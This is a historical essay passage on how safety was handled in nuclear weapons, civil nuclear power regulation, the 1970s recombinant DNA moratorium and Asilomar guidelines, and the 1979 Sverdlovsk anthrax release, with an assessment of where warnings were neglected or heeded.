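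The greatest weakness was the limited authority of the people responsible for safety. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and most of their members reported to that service. The Energy Department's top post for nuclear weapons had no permanent holder for more than three years before October 1990. Sandia's engineers could warn but not stop anything, and they made progress with the SRAM-A only after a senator and a newspaper took an interest. Congress and the president supported the coded locks from the start, which is probably why they arrived so much faster.

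Safety work often began early. Physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere three years before the first test, and the Manhattan Project set up a health division before it built the first reactor. Once weapons were finished, delays in making them safer came mostly after engineers had found both the danger and a way to fix it.

The results were mixed. Security kept the bomb from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. Los Alamos changed its methods only after a second death. There has been no accidental nuclear detonation, though luck may have helped at Goldsboro. Officials did not neglect wartime security or the risk of igniting the atmosphere, but they did neglect the safety of the older weapons that stayed on alert between 1974 and 1990. They had a specific warning and an affordable remedy throughout that period, but for most of it they did not act on the warning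 or apply the remedy.

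## Civil nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which tested bombs in Nevada, also oversaw civil nuclear power in the United States until 1975. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to encourage companies to build reactors and to protect the public from the reactors' dangers. The AEC is the best-known example of an agency with a dual mandate, which means it is responsible for both promoting and regulating a technology.

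*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), published by the AEC's successor, traces the government's hurry mainly to fear that the Soviet Union would get ahead. Electricity companies were less eager, because reactors cost more than coal plants and promised no quick profit. The AEC had to win them over, and its officials worried that strict rules would drive them away. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby warned that the new industry might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

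The first serious conflict came a year later. A group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction three to one, and the AEC refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan.

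The AEC had an argument for going ahead, since the company still needed a separate licence to run the reactor and had promised tests to answer the experts' questions. But refusing that licence would have been much harder once the plant was built. In October 1966, after the reactor had started up, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted. Very little radioactivity escaped.

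### WASH-740 and the limit on liability

Companies also worried about being sued after an accident. Congress was considering a law to protect them, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an estimate of how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory's 1957 report, known as WASH-740, estimated that an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage if a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed.

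The AEC polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor each year, while admitting that nobody could know the figure. If that estimate was right, each reactor would cause an average of 0.0034 deaths a year, or about one every three centuries. For the next twenty years, the argument over reactor safety was largely about that probability.

Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but this did not satisfy the manufacturers. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that his company would stop work on a plant it was building unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited what the owners would have to pay. Walker and Wellock call the $500 million figure rather arbitrary. Private and government cover together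 came to $560 million, 8% of the damage estimated in WASH-740.

The limit made part of the cost of a very large accident an externality, because the owners were no longer liable for all of it. They could still lose an expensive plant, and victims could now expect money that a bankrupt company might not have had. The same law strengthened safety oversight. Senator Clinton Anderson, angry about the Detroit reactor, added clauses that made the expert committee a statutory body and its reports public. The AEC disliked these clauses but accepted them to get the insurance. Congress later moved most of the burden of compensation to the reactor owners, who now share a pool of more than $16 billion.

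### An update the AEC kept to itself

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for a new version of WASH-740, expecting better results. The results were worse because reactors had become larger. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new estimates as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage.

The AEC tried to offset these figures by showing that a major accident was improbable. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that a contractor with very little operating data could say only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could mean two a year. A second method, which relied partly on judgement, gave probabilities so small that a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had only one accident. The AEC's own staff considered both estimates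 useless.

The AEC did not publish the update. It refused requests from anti-nuclear groups and a senator, and released the work only in 1973, when a lawyer threatened to sue. Its doubts about the probabilities were reasonable, but did not justify withholding the estimate of consequences. The public did not know that the AEC's reassurance depended on a probability that the AEC knew it could not calculate.

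### Emergency cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the used fuel is radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. Until the mid-1960s, engineers believed that the containment building would hold the radioactivity even if that system failed. In 1966 members of the expert committee realised that the core of one of the new, larger reactors might melt through the building's floor. Emergency cooling then became the main protection against a disaster, although almost nobody had tested it.

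The AEC was badly overstretched. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so the caseload per employee more than quadrupled. It had planned a test reactor in Idaho to study the loss of cooling water, but moved money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder programme, over the objections of its regulatory staff and the expert committee. An industry group saw no need to study extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur."

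In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the cooling water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result proved little about how a real one would behave, but nobody had predicted it. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that forced some plants to run at lower temperatures.

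Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories doubted that these rules were enough. Public hearings began in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. Opponents accused the AEC of silencing a staff member who disagreed with it. The final rule made small but important changes. In full tests at the Idaho reactor, which began only in 1978, emergency cooling worked better than the models had predicted.

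That good result doesn't excuse the AEC, which had approved dozens of large reactors that relied on a system it had barely tested, and had chosen to spend the test money elsewhere.

By then even some of the AEC's supporters in Congress wanted to break it up. The energy crisis of 1973–74 added another reason, because President Nixon hoped a separate agency would license plants faster. In 1974 Congress gave research and promotion to one new body and regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

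### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a new study of accident probabilities. The AEC's leaders hoped he would "bury" WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, said he was against the study if it showed even one death. Nearly 60 experts worked on the resulting report, WASH-1400, which cost several million dollars.

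Rasmussen's team combined diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. The probability of any path is the product of the probabilities along it. The team used fault trees to estimate the probabilities at the branches. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

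Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency system has two pumps, either of which is enough. If each pump fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. The chance of a break with no cooling is then

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million a year.

If both pumps share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the emergency system fails about 11 times in 10,000, and the danger is 11 times as great. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single fault a common-cause failure. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the backups.

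The study's 1974 draft estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year. Most experts had assumed one in a million. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most to the risk, whereas the AEC had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The study also found that most meltdowns would harm few people, and its executive summary compared the risks of nuclear power favourably with those of dam failures and air crashes.

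Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led a review of the study for the NRC in 1978. His group wanted regulators to make more use of event and fault trees. But it could not tell whether the study's final probabilities were too high or too low, and it was sure that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also criticised the statistics, the handling of common-cause failures and a text so obscure that outsiders could hardly check it. The group thought the executive summary did not fairly describe the report, and the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

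### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators cut it to a trickle because their instruments seemed to show too much water in the system. About half the core melted. The containment held, and less than a millionth of the reactor's radioactive iodine escaped. Walker and Wellock report that careful studies over two decades found no increase in cancer nearby that could be attributed to the accident.

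President Carter appointed a commission under Dartmouth College president John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It concluded in October 1979 that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it put much of the blame on the people who had prepared them. Their training was greatly deficient even though it met the NRC's standards. The simulator they practised on could not reproduce what they saw on the morning of the accident, when the water level appeared to rise while the pressure fell.

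The same thing had already happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, gives his account in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. His crew also cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. He wanted the company to send operators new instructions, but his proposal stalled internally and none went out before the accident.

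Dunn's warning was specific, and a letter to the plants would have cost almost nothing. I know of no better-documented case of neglect at an American civil reactor.

The Kemeny Commission also found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook survived in the NRC five years after Congress had separated promotion from regulation. It thought the existing rules were already so long and complicated that companies worked at complying with them instead of thinking about safety, so it did not simply ask for more.

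### The industry inspects itself

The electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident. Every company with a nuclear plant joined. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the chief executives of all member companies, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of the others. The companies' jointly owned insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

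In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why companies accepted this. After the Three Mile Island accident, they believed another one anywhere could close every plant in the country, so each had a strong interest in how the others behaved. Most were also regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by sharing what they knew.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left.

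American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year to fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit for these improvements, but the NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to avoid shutdowns.

Both inspectorates missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had wanted an earlier inspection for such leaks but let the owner delay it several weeks. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to save the company money had strongly influenced that decision.

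### Warnings before Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986 during a test for which operators had switched off safety systems. Early accounts mostly blamed the operators. In 1992 an international advisory group gave more weight to the design, particularly control rods that could briefly increase the reactor's power as they went in to shut it down. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected it or properly warned the operators at Chernobyl.

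Japan's case is better documented. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and had raised its estimate to about 6 metres by 2009. The ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level. In 2002, a government earthquake panel had warned that a great tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's east coast. When TEPCO's engineers applied that warning to the plant in 2008, they calculated a flood height of up to 15.7 metres.

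Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, heard the result that summer. He decided to ask a civil engineering society to study the method further and did not order new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about 15 metres flooded the plant and knocked out nearly all its backup power, and three cores melted.

Without building a sea wall, TEPCO could have made the rooms that held electrical equipment watertight or put spare generators on higher ground, at a small fraction of the cost of the accident. The company's defenders say that the 2008 figure came from a disputed forecast and that a sea wall would have taken years. Japanese courts have acquitted the former executives of criminal negligence, partly because judges did not think the forecast reliable enough to require them to shut the plant. The Japanese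 parliament's investigation called the disaster man-made and found that the regulator had been too close to the industry. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement that Congress had ended in the United States 37 years earlier.

### The argument that nuclear power is over-regulated

Nuclear power has nevertheless caused very few deaths relative to the electricity it has produced. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research website, estimates 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power, compared with 24.6 for coal and 2.8 for gas, mostly from air pollution. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and about 2,300 deaths from the stress of evacuating Fukushima.

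Ritchie counts 433 deaths from Chernobyl, but some estimates of eventual cancer deaths are far higher. If the true number were 60,000, near the top of the range, the nuclear rate would rise to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, still less than a quarter of the rate for gas. Safety rules helped to keep the nuclear rate low, but the comparison shows that a rule can lead to more deaths if it makes reactors so expensive that companies burn coal instead.

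How much the rules raised costs is disputed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) broke down the cost of American plants over five decades and found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, the opposite of what usually happens in manufacturing. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase.

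Critics of regulation answer that its effects would appear in soft costs. When a rule changes during construction, engineers must redraw plans and workers must wait or redo finished work. Strict quality checks also require more supervisors and paperwork. Jack Devanney, in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), particularly blames the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". He argues that it has no natural stopping point, because whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper, regulators can call another precaution affordable. Poor management and a shortage of experienced builders also raise soft costs, so a breakdown by type of expense cannot fully separate their effects from those of regulation.

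### The 2025 order and its aftermath

Critics of the NRC have won much of what they wanted. In 2024 the ADVANCE Act required the agency to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations entirely, decide on new reactors within 18 months, and reconsider the principle that Devanney attacks. His order also cut to the legal minimum the work of the expert safety committee that had questioned the Detroit reactor and warned about melting cores.

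The following month the president dismissed NRC commissioner Chris Hanson. No president had dismissed a sitting commissioner before, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The dismissal may matter more than any single rule, because Congress created the NRC to make safety decisions that the promoters of nuclear power could not easily overturn.

The order gave the NRC nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to complete them, so the final versions are due in November 2026. The revision was still in progress in July 2026, when the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a Washington think tank, published *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a history of attempts to reform the agency. In it, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) favour targeted reforms. Any effect of the new rules on accidents will take years to appear, if it can be measured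 at all.

### The four questions

Civil nuclear power eventually received far more resources for safety than most industries. But the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was short of staff when reactor orders boomed in the late 1960s, and it took money from the research it most needed.

The Atomic Energy Commission's safety experts could only advise, and the commissioners overruled them on the Detroit reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant and has done so. Its authority has depended on its willingness to close plants, as the contrast between Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse shows, and on its independence from the White House.

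Work on safety began before the first commercial reactor, and the Atomic Energy Commission's early radiation limits followed the best scientific advice available. The serious delays came later, when people in the industry or government had identified a particular danger and did not act on it.

Nuclear power's overall safety record is very good compared with that of coal and gas, so it is hard to argue that the world has spent too little on nuclear safety in total. But the AEC neglected emergency cooling in the late 1960s, Babcock & Wilcox neglected the warning from Davis-Besse, and TEPCO neglected the tsunami risk after 2008. An industry can spend too much on some precautions and still neglect others that are cheap and urgent.

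## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop certain gene-splicing experiments. The experiments had hurt nobody, and no government had asked for a pause. The events that followed are the strongest historical evidence against the claim that people who build new technologies neglect safety.

Biologists combine DNA from different organisms using plasmids, small loops of DNA that many bacteria carry outside their main chromosome. A researcher cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme and mixes it with fragments of DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some of the fragments stick to the cut ends and close the loop. The researcher then puts the loop into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA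 Research*, the foreign DNA usually amounts to one gene or less, while the bacterium has thousands of its own.

### What the biologists feared

The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*. Many strains live in the human gut, where they can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A dangerous gene might therefore spread from one laboratory worker to the public.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object that the virus's genes might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the part of the work that raised this concern. Fredrickson is not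 a neutral witness, because he later issued the American rules for recombinant DNA research as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research.

The danger was uncertain even for SV40. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccines, but experts who met in January 1973 knew of no change in cancer rates among the millions of people who had received them. Some scientists already thought the benefits of their research outweighed the danger. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told the same meeting that if researchers believed in their mission of controlling cancer, "it behooves us to accept some risk."

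A new enzyme soon made splicing much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that each made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

### The Berg letter and the moratorium

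In 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* and two other journals. They asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The letter also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

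Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so full compliance is hard to prove. But a scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing the results, and publication would have exposed the breach. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

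### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 90 American scientists and 60 from twelve other countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They found it hard to agree, partly because scientists in each speciality feared that outsiders would restrict their work. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

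Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted the idea that helped most, which was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory so that an escape would matter much less. This is called biological containment, as distinct from physical containment by walls, filters and sealed cabinets.

On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about negligence claims and suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up making their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it the next day, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording.

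In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) said that most work could resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Containment should start strict and change as knowledge improved. For the time being, they wanted no experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes, and none that used more than ten litres of culture to make potentially harmful products.

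### How the NIH guidelines worked

The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules. The full guidelines followed in June 1976, and NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for procedures likely to create airborne droplets. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards so that microbes would not drift out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

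There were also three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that normally cannot settle in the human gut. EK2 meant using a version so weak that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million would preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals or people to confirm that weakness.

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) shows how the NIH combined the two scales. The table gives examples for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert random fragments of an organism's genome and may pick up an unknown harmful gene.

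| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

A researcher who first purified a single harmless bird gene could drop one level on either scale.

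The two kinds of barrier multiply each other's effect. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria. If the whole litre escaped, the EK2 standard would still allow about 10,000 survivors. Suppose, though, that good laboratory practice lets out only one bacterium in a million. Then a million escape from each litre, and the expected number of survivors is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.01,

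or one for every 100 litres. This holds only if the barriers fail independently.

The rules held back some research. By January 1977 no bacterium had qualified as EK3, so shotgun experiments with human DNA could be done only in the few P4 laboratories. The NIH also banned some experiments outright, including any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment.

The guidelines were not law, but federal agencies could enforce them on anyone whose research they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Britain wrote its own rules, which banned nothing outright. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how a committee of European biologists left each country to choose between the American and British systems.

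### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not trust the scientists or the NIH. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand.

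The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. The board's members had no stake in the research, yet they reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, which is some evidence that the guidelines were not merely self-serving. It also suggests that the organisers of Asilomar could have involved the public earlier without the research being stopped.

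### Testing the danger and relaxing the rules

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. By then several signatories of the Berg letter had changed their minds. So had Curtiss, who now wanted looser rules for K-12, according to the National Library of Medicine.

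The NIH took another eighteen months to act on this. It mailed its proposals to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The revised guidelines of December 1978 lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest entirely. They also required each institution's safety committee to include at least two outsiders. After that, the NIH amended the rules about every three months, mostly to loosen them.

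The NIH completed the plan for its formal programme to study the risks only in September 1979, nine months after the first big relaxation of its guidelines. In the best-known test, NIH scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened *E. coli* and looked for infections and tumours in animals. The NIH found the results reassuring, but some other scientists drew the opposite conclusion because some animals did become infected.

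According to the environmental magazine Grist, the historian Susan Wright criticized the planners for choosing their test partly for its effect on the public. One of them admitted that testing known pathogens made more scientific sense but would take them "politically in the wrong direction". The magazine also claims that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal, although *Science* published the team's main papers in 1979. Wright's point about motives is stronger, because researchers who want permission to continue are poor judges of which test would be hardest to pass.

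### Were the fears mistaken, or did the precautions work?

A clean record under strict rules fits both explanations. But if the precautions had been preventing harm, accidents should have become more common as the NIH exempted more experiments from the rules. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

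If each of a million clones had carried an independent 3-in-a-million chance of causing visible harm, the chance of seeing no harm would have been about 5%. So the risk from a typical clone was probably lower than 3 in a million. But a small rise in cancer among laboratory workers decades later might have gone unnoticed.

The fears about ordinary experiments therefore look mostly mistaken. The precautions may still have removed some danger, because the signatories of the Berg letter had imagined researchers using many strains of *E. coli*, including some that thrive in the gut, and the guidelines steered researchers towards K-12 and weaker versions of it. The record provides no evidence that the forbidden experiments with dangerous pathogens would have been safe.

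The pause was justified even though the fear behind it was mistaken, because in 1974 nobody could rule out a contagious accident, and a pause of about seven months was minor by comparison. The restrictions that remained after the Falmouth meeting are harder to defend on safety grounds, though part of the delay in lifting them went to the public consultation that critics had demanded.

### What Asilomar left out

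Asilomar is a good example of care about safety but a poor one of care about security, because the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. An international treaty against these weapons was about to take effect, on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), and many people wrongly thought it had settled the matter. The Soviet Union had recently started a huge secret weapons programme, and members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

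The conference gave ethics little more attention. Inf'OGM (2025), a French group critical of genetic engineering, quotes the biologist Robert Sinsheimer's complaint that the conference did not explicitly consider the wider implications, including the eventual engineering of human beings. The campaign group GMWatch (2025) quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that it dealt with "the means, not the ends". The best reply is that a narrow agenda made agreement possible. The participants barely settled laboratory safety in the time they had, and could hardly have settled the future of human genetics as well.

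Critics also objected that scientists were writing their own rules. In an open letter to the conference, the activist group Science for the People said that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The NIH had a conflict of interest too, since it paid for the research it was regulating, much as the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it licensed. Yet the NIH made the rules stricter than the researchers had proposed, and it later added lawyers, ethicists and other outsiders to its advisory committee.

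The guidelines did not bind private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. From 1980, companies could submit their work to the NIH, and many did. A few cities and states made the guidelines compulsory.

### Why restraint was possible

The field was small enough for most of its leaders to attend one conference, and they depended heavily on one funder. There was also little money to be made yet, though that was starting to change. A few weeks before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the other participants had known, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly.

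Competition for scientific credit was fierce even without commercial pressure. In 1971 Watson, who ran Cold Spring Harbor, told Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, how Watson could force him to hand over samples of hybrid viruses. Lewis wanted anyone who received the samples to acknowledge the hazards first. This rivalry did not prevent the pause, perhaps because everyone stopped together and expected to restart within months. Laboratory workers would also have been among the first victims of an accident, so the danger was only partly an externality.

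In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes the outcome as 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of the participants. They did not try to agree on one statement. The entreaties included a condemnation of biological weapons and proposed ways to assess the risk of releasing engineered organisms. Others dealt with AI tools for biology and with "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, against which people might have no defence.

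Ten per cent support is far below the near-unanimous vote of 1975, but the subject was much broader and the participants more varied. Even so, Cobb reports almost no debate about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement in which civil society groups disputed the meeting's authority before it had finished.

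### The four questions

Most of the resources devoted to safety went into special laboratories, weakened bacteria, committee work and delay. A count of spending on "safety research" would leave out nearly all of this and make the field look more careless than it was.

The Berg letter had no authority beyond the reputations of the people who signed it. The NIH guidelines had much more, because few university biologists could work without federal money, but nobody had similar power over companies.

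Work on safety began very early. The Berg letter appeared two years after the first report of the technique, which did not yet have any practical use. Research on the size of the risk came later than it should have, since the NIH needed those results to decide which rules to keep.

The precautions probably did not prevent a disaster, since one was unlikely even without them. But they let the research continue while scientists found out how dangerous it was, and laboratories around the world still use safety levels that grew out of them. Researchers took a speculative danger seriously, accepted limits on their work and relaxed the rules when the evidence changed, so it is false that safety is always neglected in new-technology projects.

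## Dangerous pathogens and made-to-order DNA

The biologists at Asilomar argued in front of reporters and published their rules. Other scientists, who worked on dangerous microbes in military secrecy or for so long that the work became routine, have a worse safety record, and their failures have sometimes harmed people outside the laboratory.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. People can catch it by handling or eating infected meat, but the deadliest form comes from breathing in the bacterium's spores. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

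The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, and independent scientists could not investigate in the city until 1992. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) instead worked from a list of the dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, and from pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team also read gravestones and asked relatives where patients had been in early April.

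They then mapped 66 patients, mostly by their daytime locations. Sixty of them fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther out, sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military classes inside the strip that began on Monday 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever again that month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later.

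Contaminated meat can't easily explain why the victims were in a straight line downwind of a military laboratory. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, but they could not find out what caused the release. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote, from a second-hand account, that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started without replacing it.

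Some of the Soviet delegates at Asilomar had been involved in the same programme. The Soviet Union secretly maintained and expanded it for decades despite the treaty against biological weapons, as Infection Control Today notes. Tens of thousands of people eventually took part, many at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and a scientist who complained publicly about safety would have exposed the programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, said the KGB had admitted that military work had caused the outbreak. He had been the region's top Communist Party official when it happened.

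Because the cause is uncertain, it is hard to say how easily the military could have prevented the accident, but its silence afterwards is easier to judge. Local doctors gave out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, while posters warned residents about uninspected meat. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known what they were dealing with.

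### The influenza of 1977

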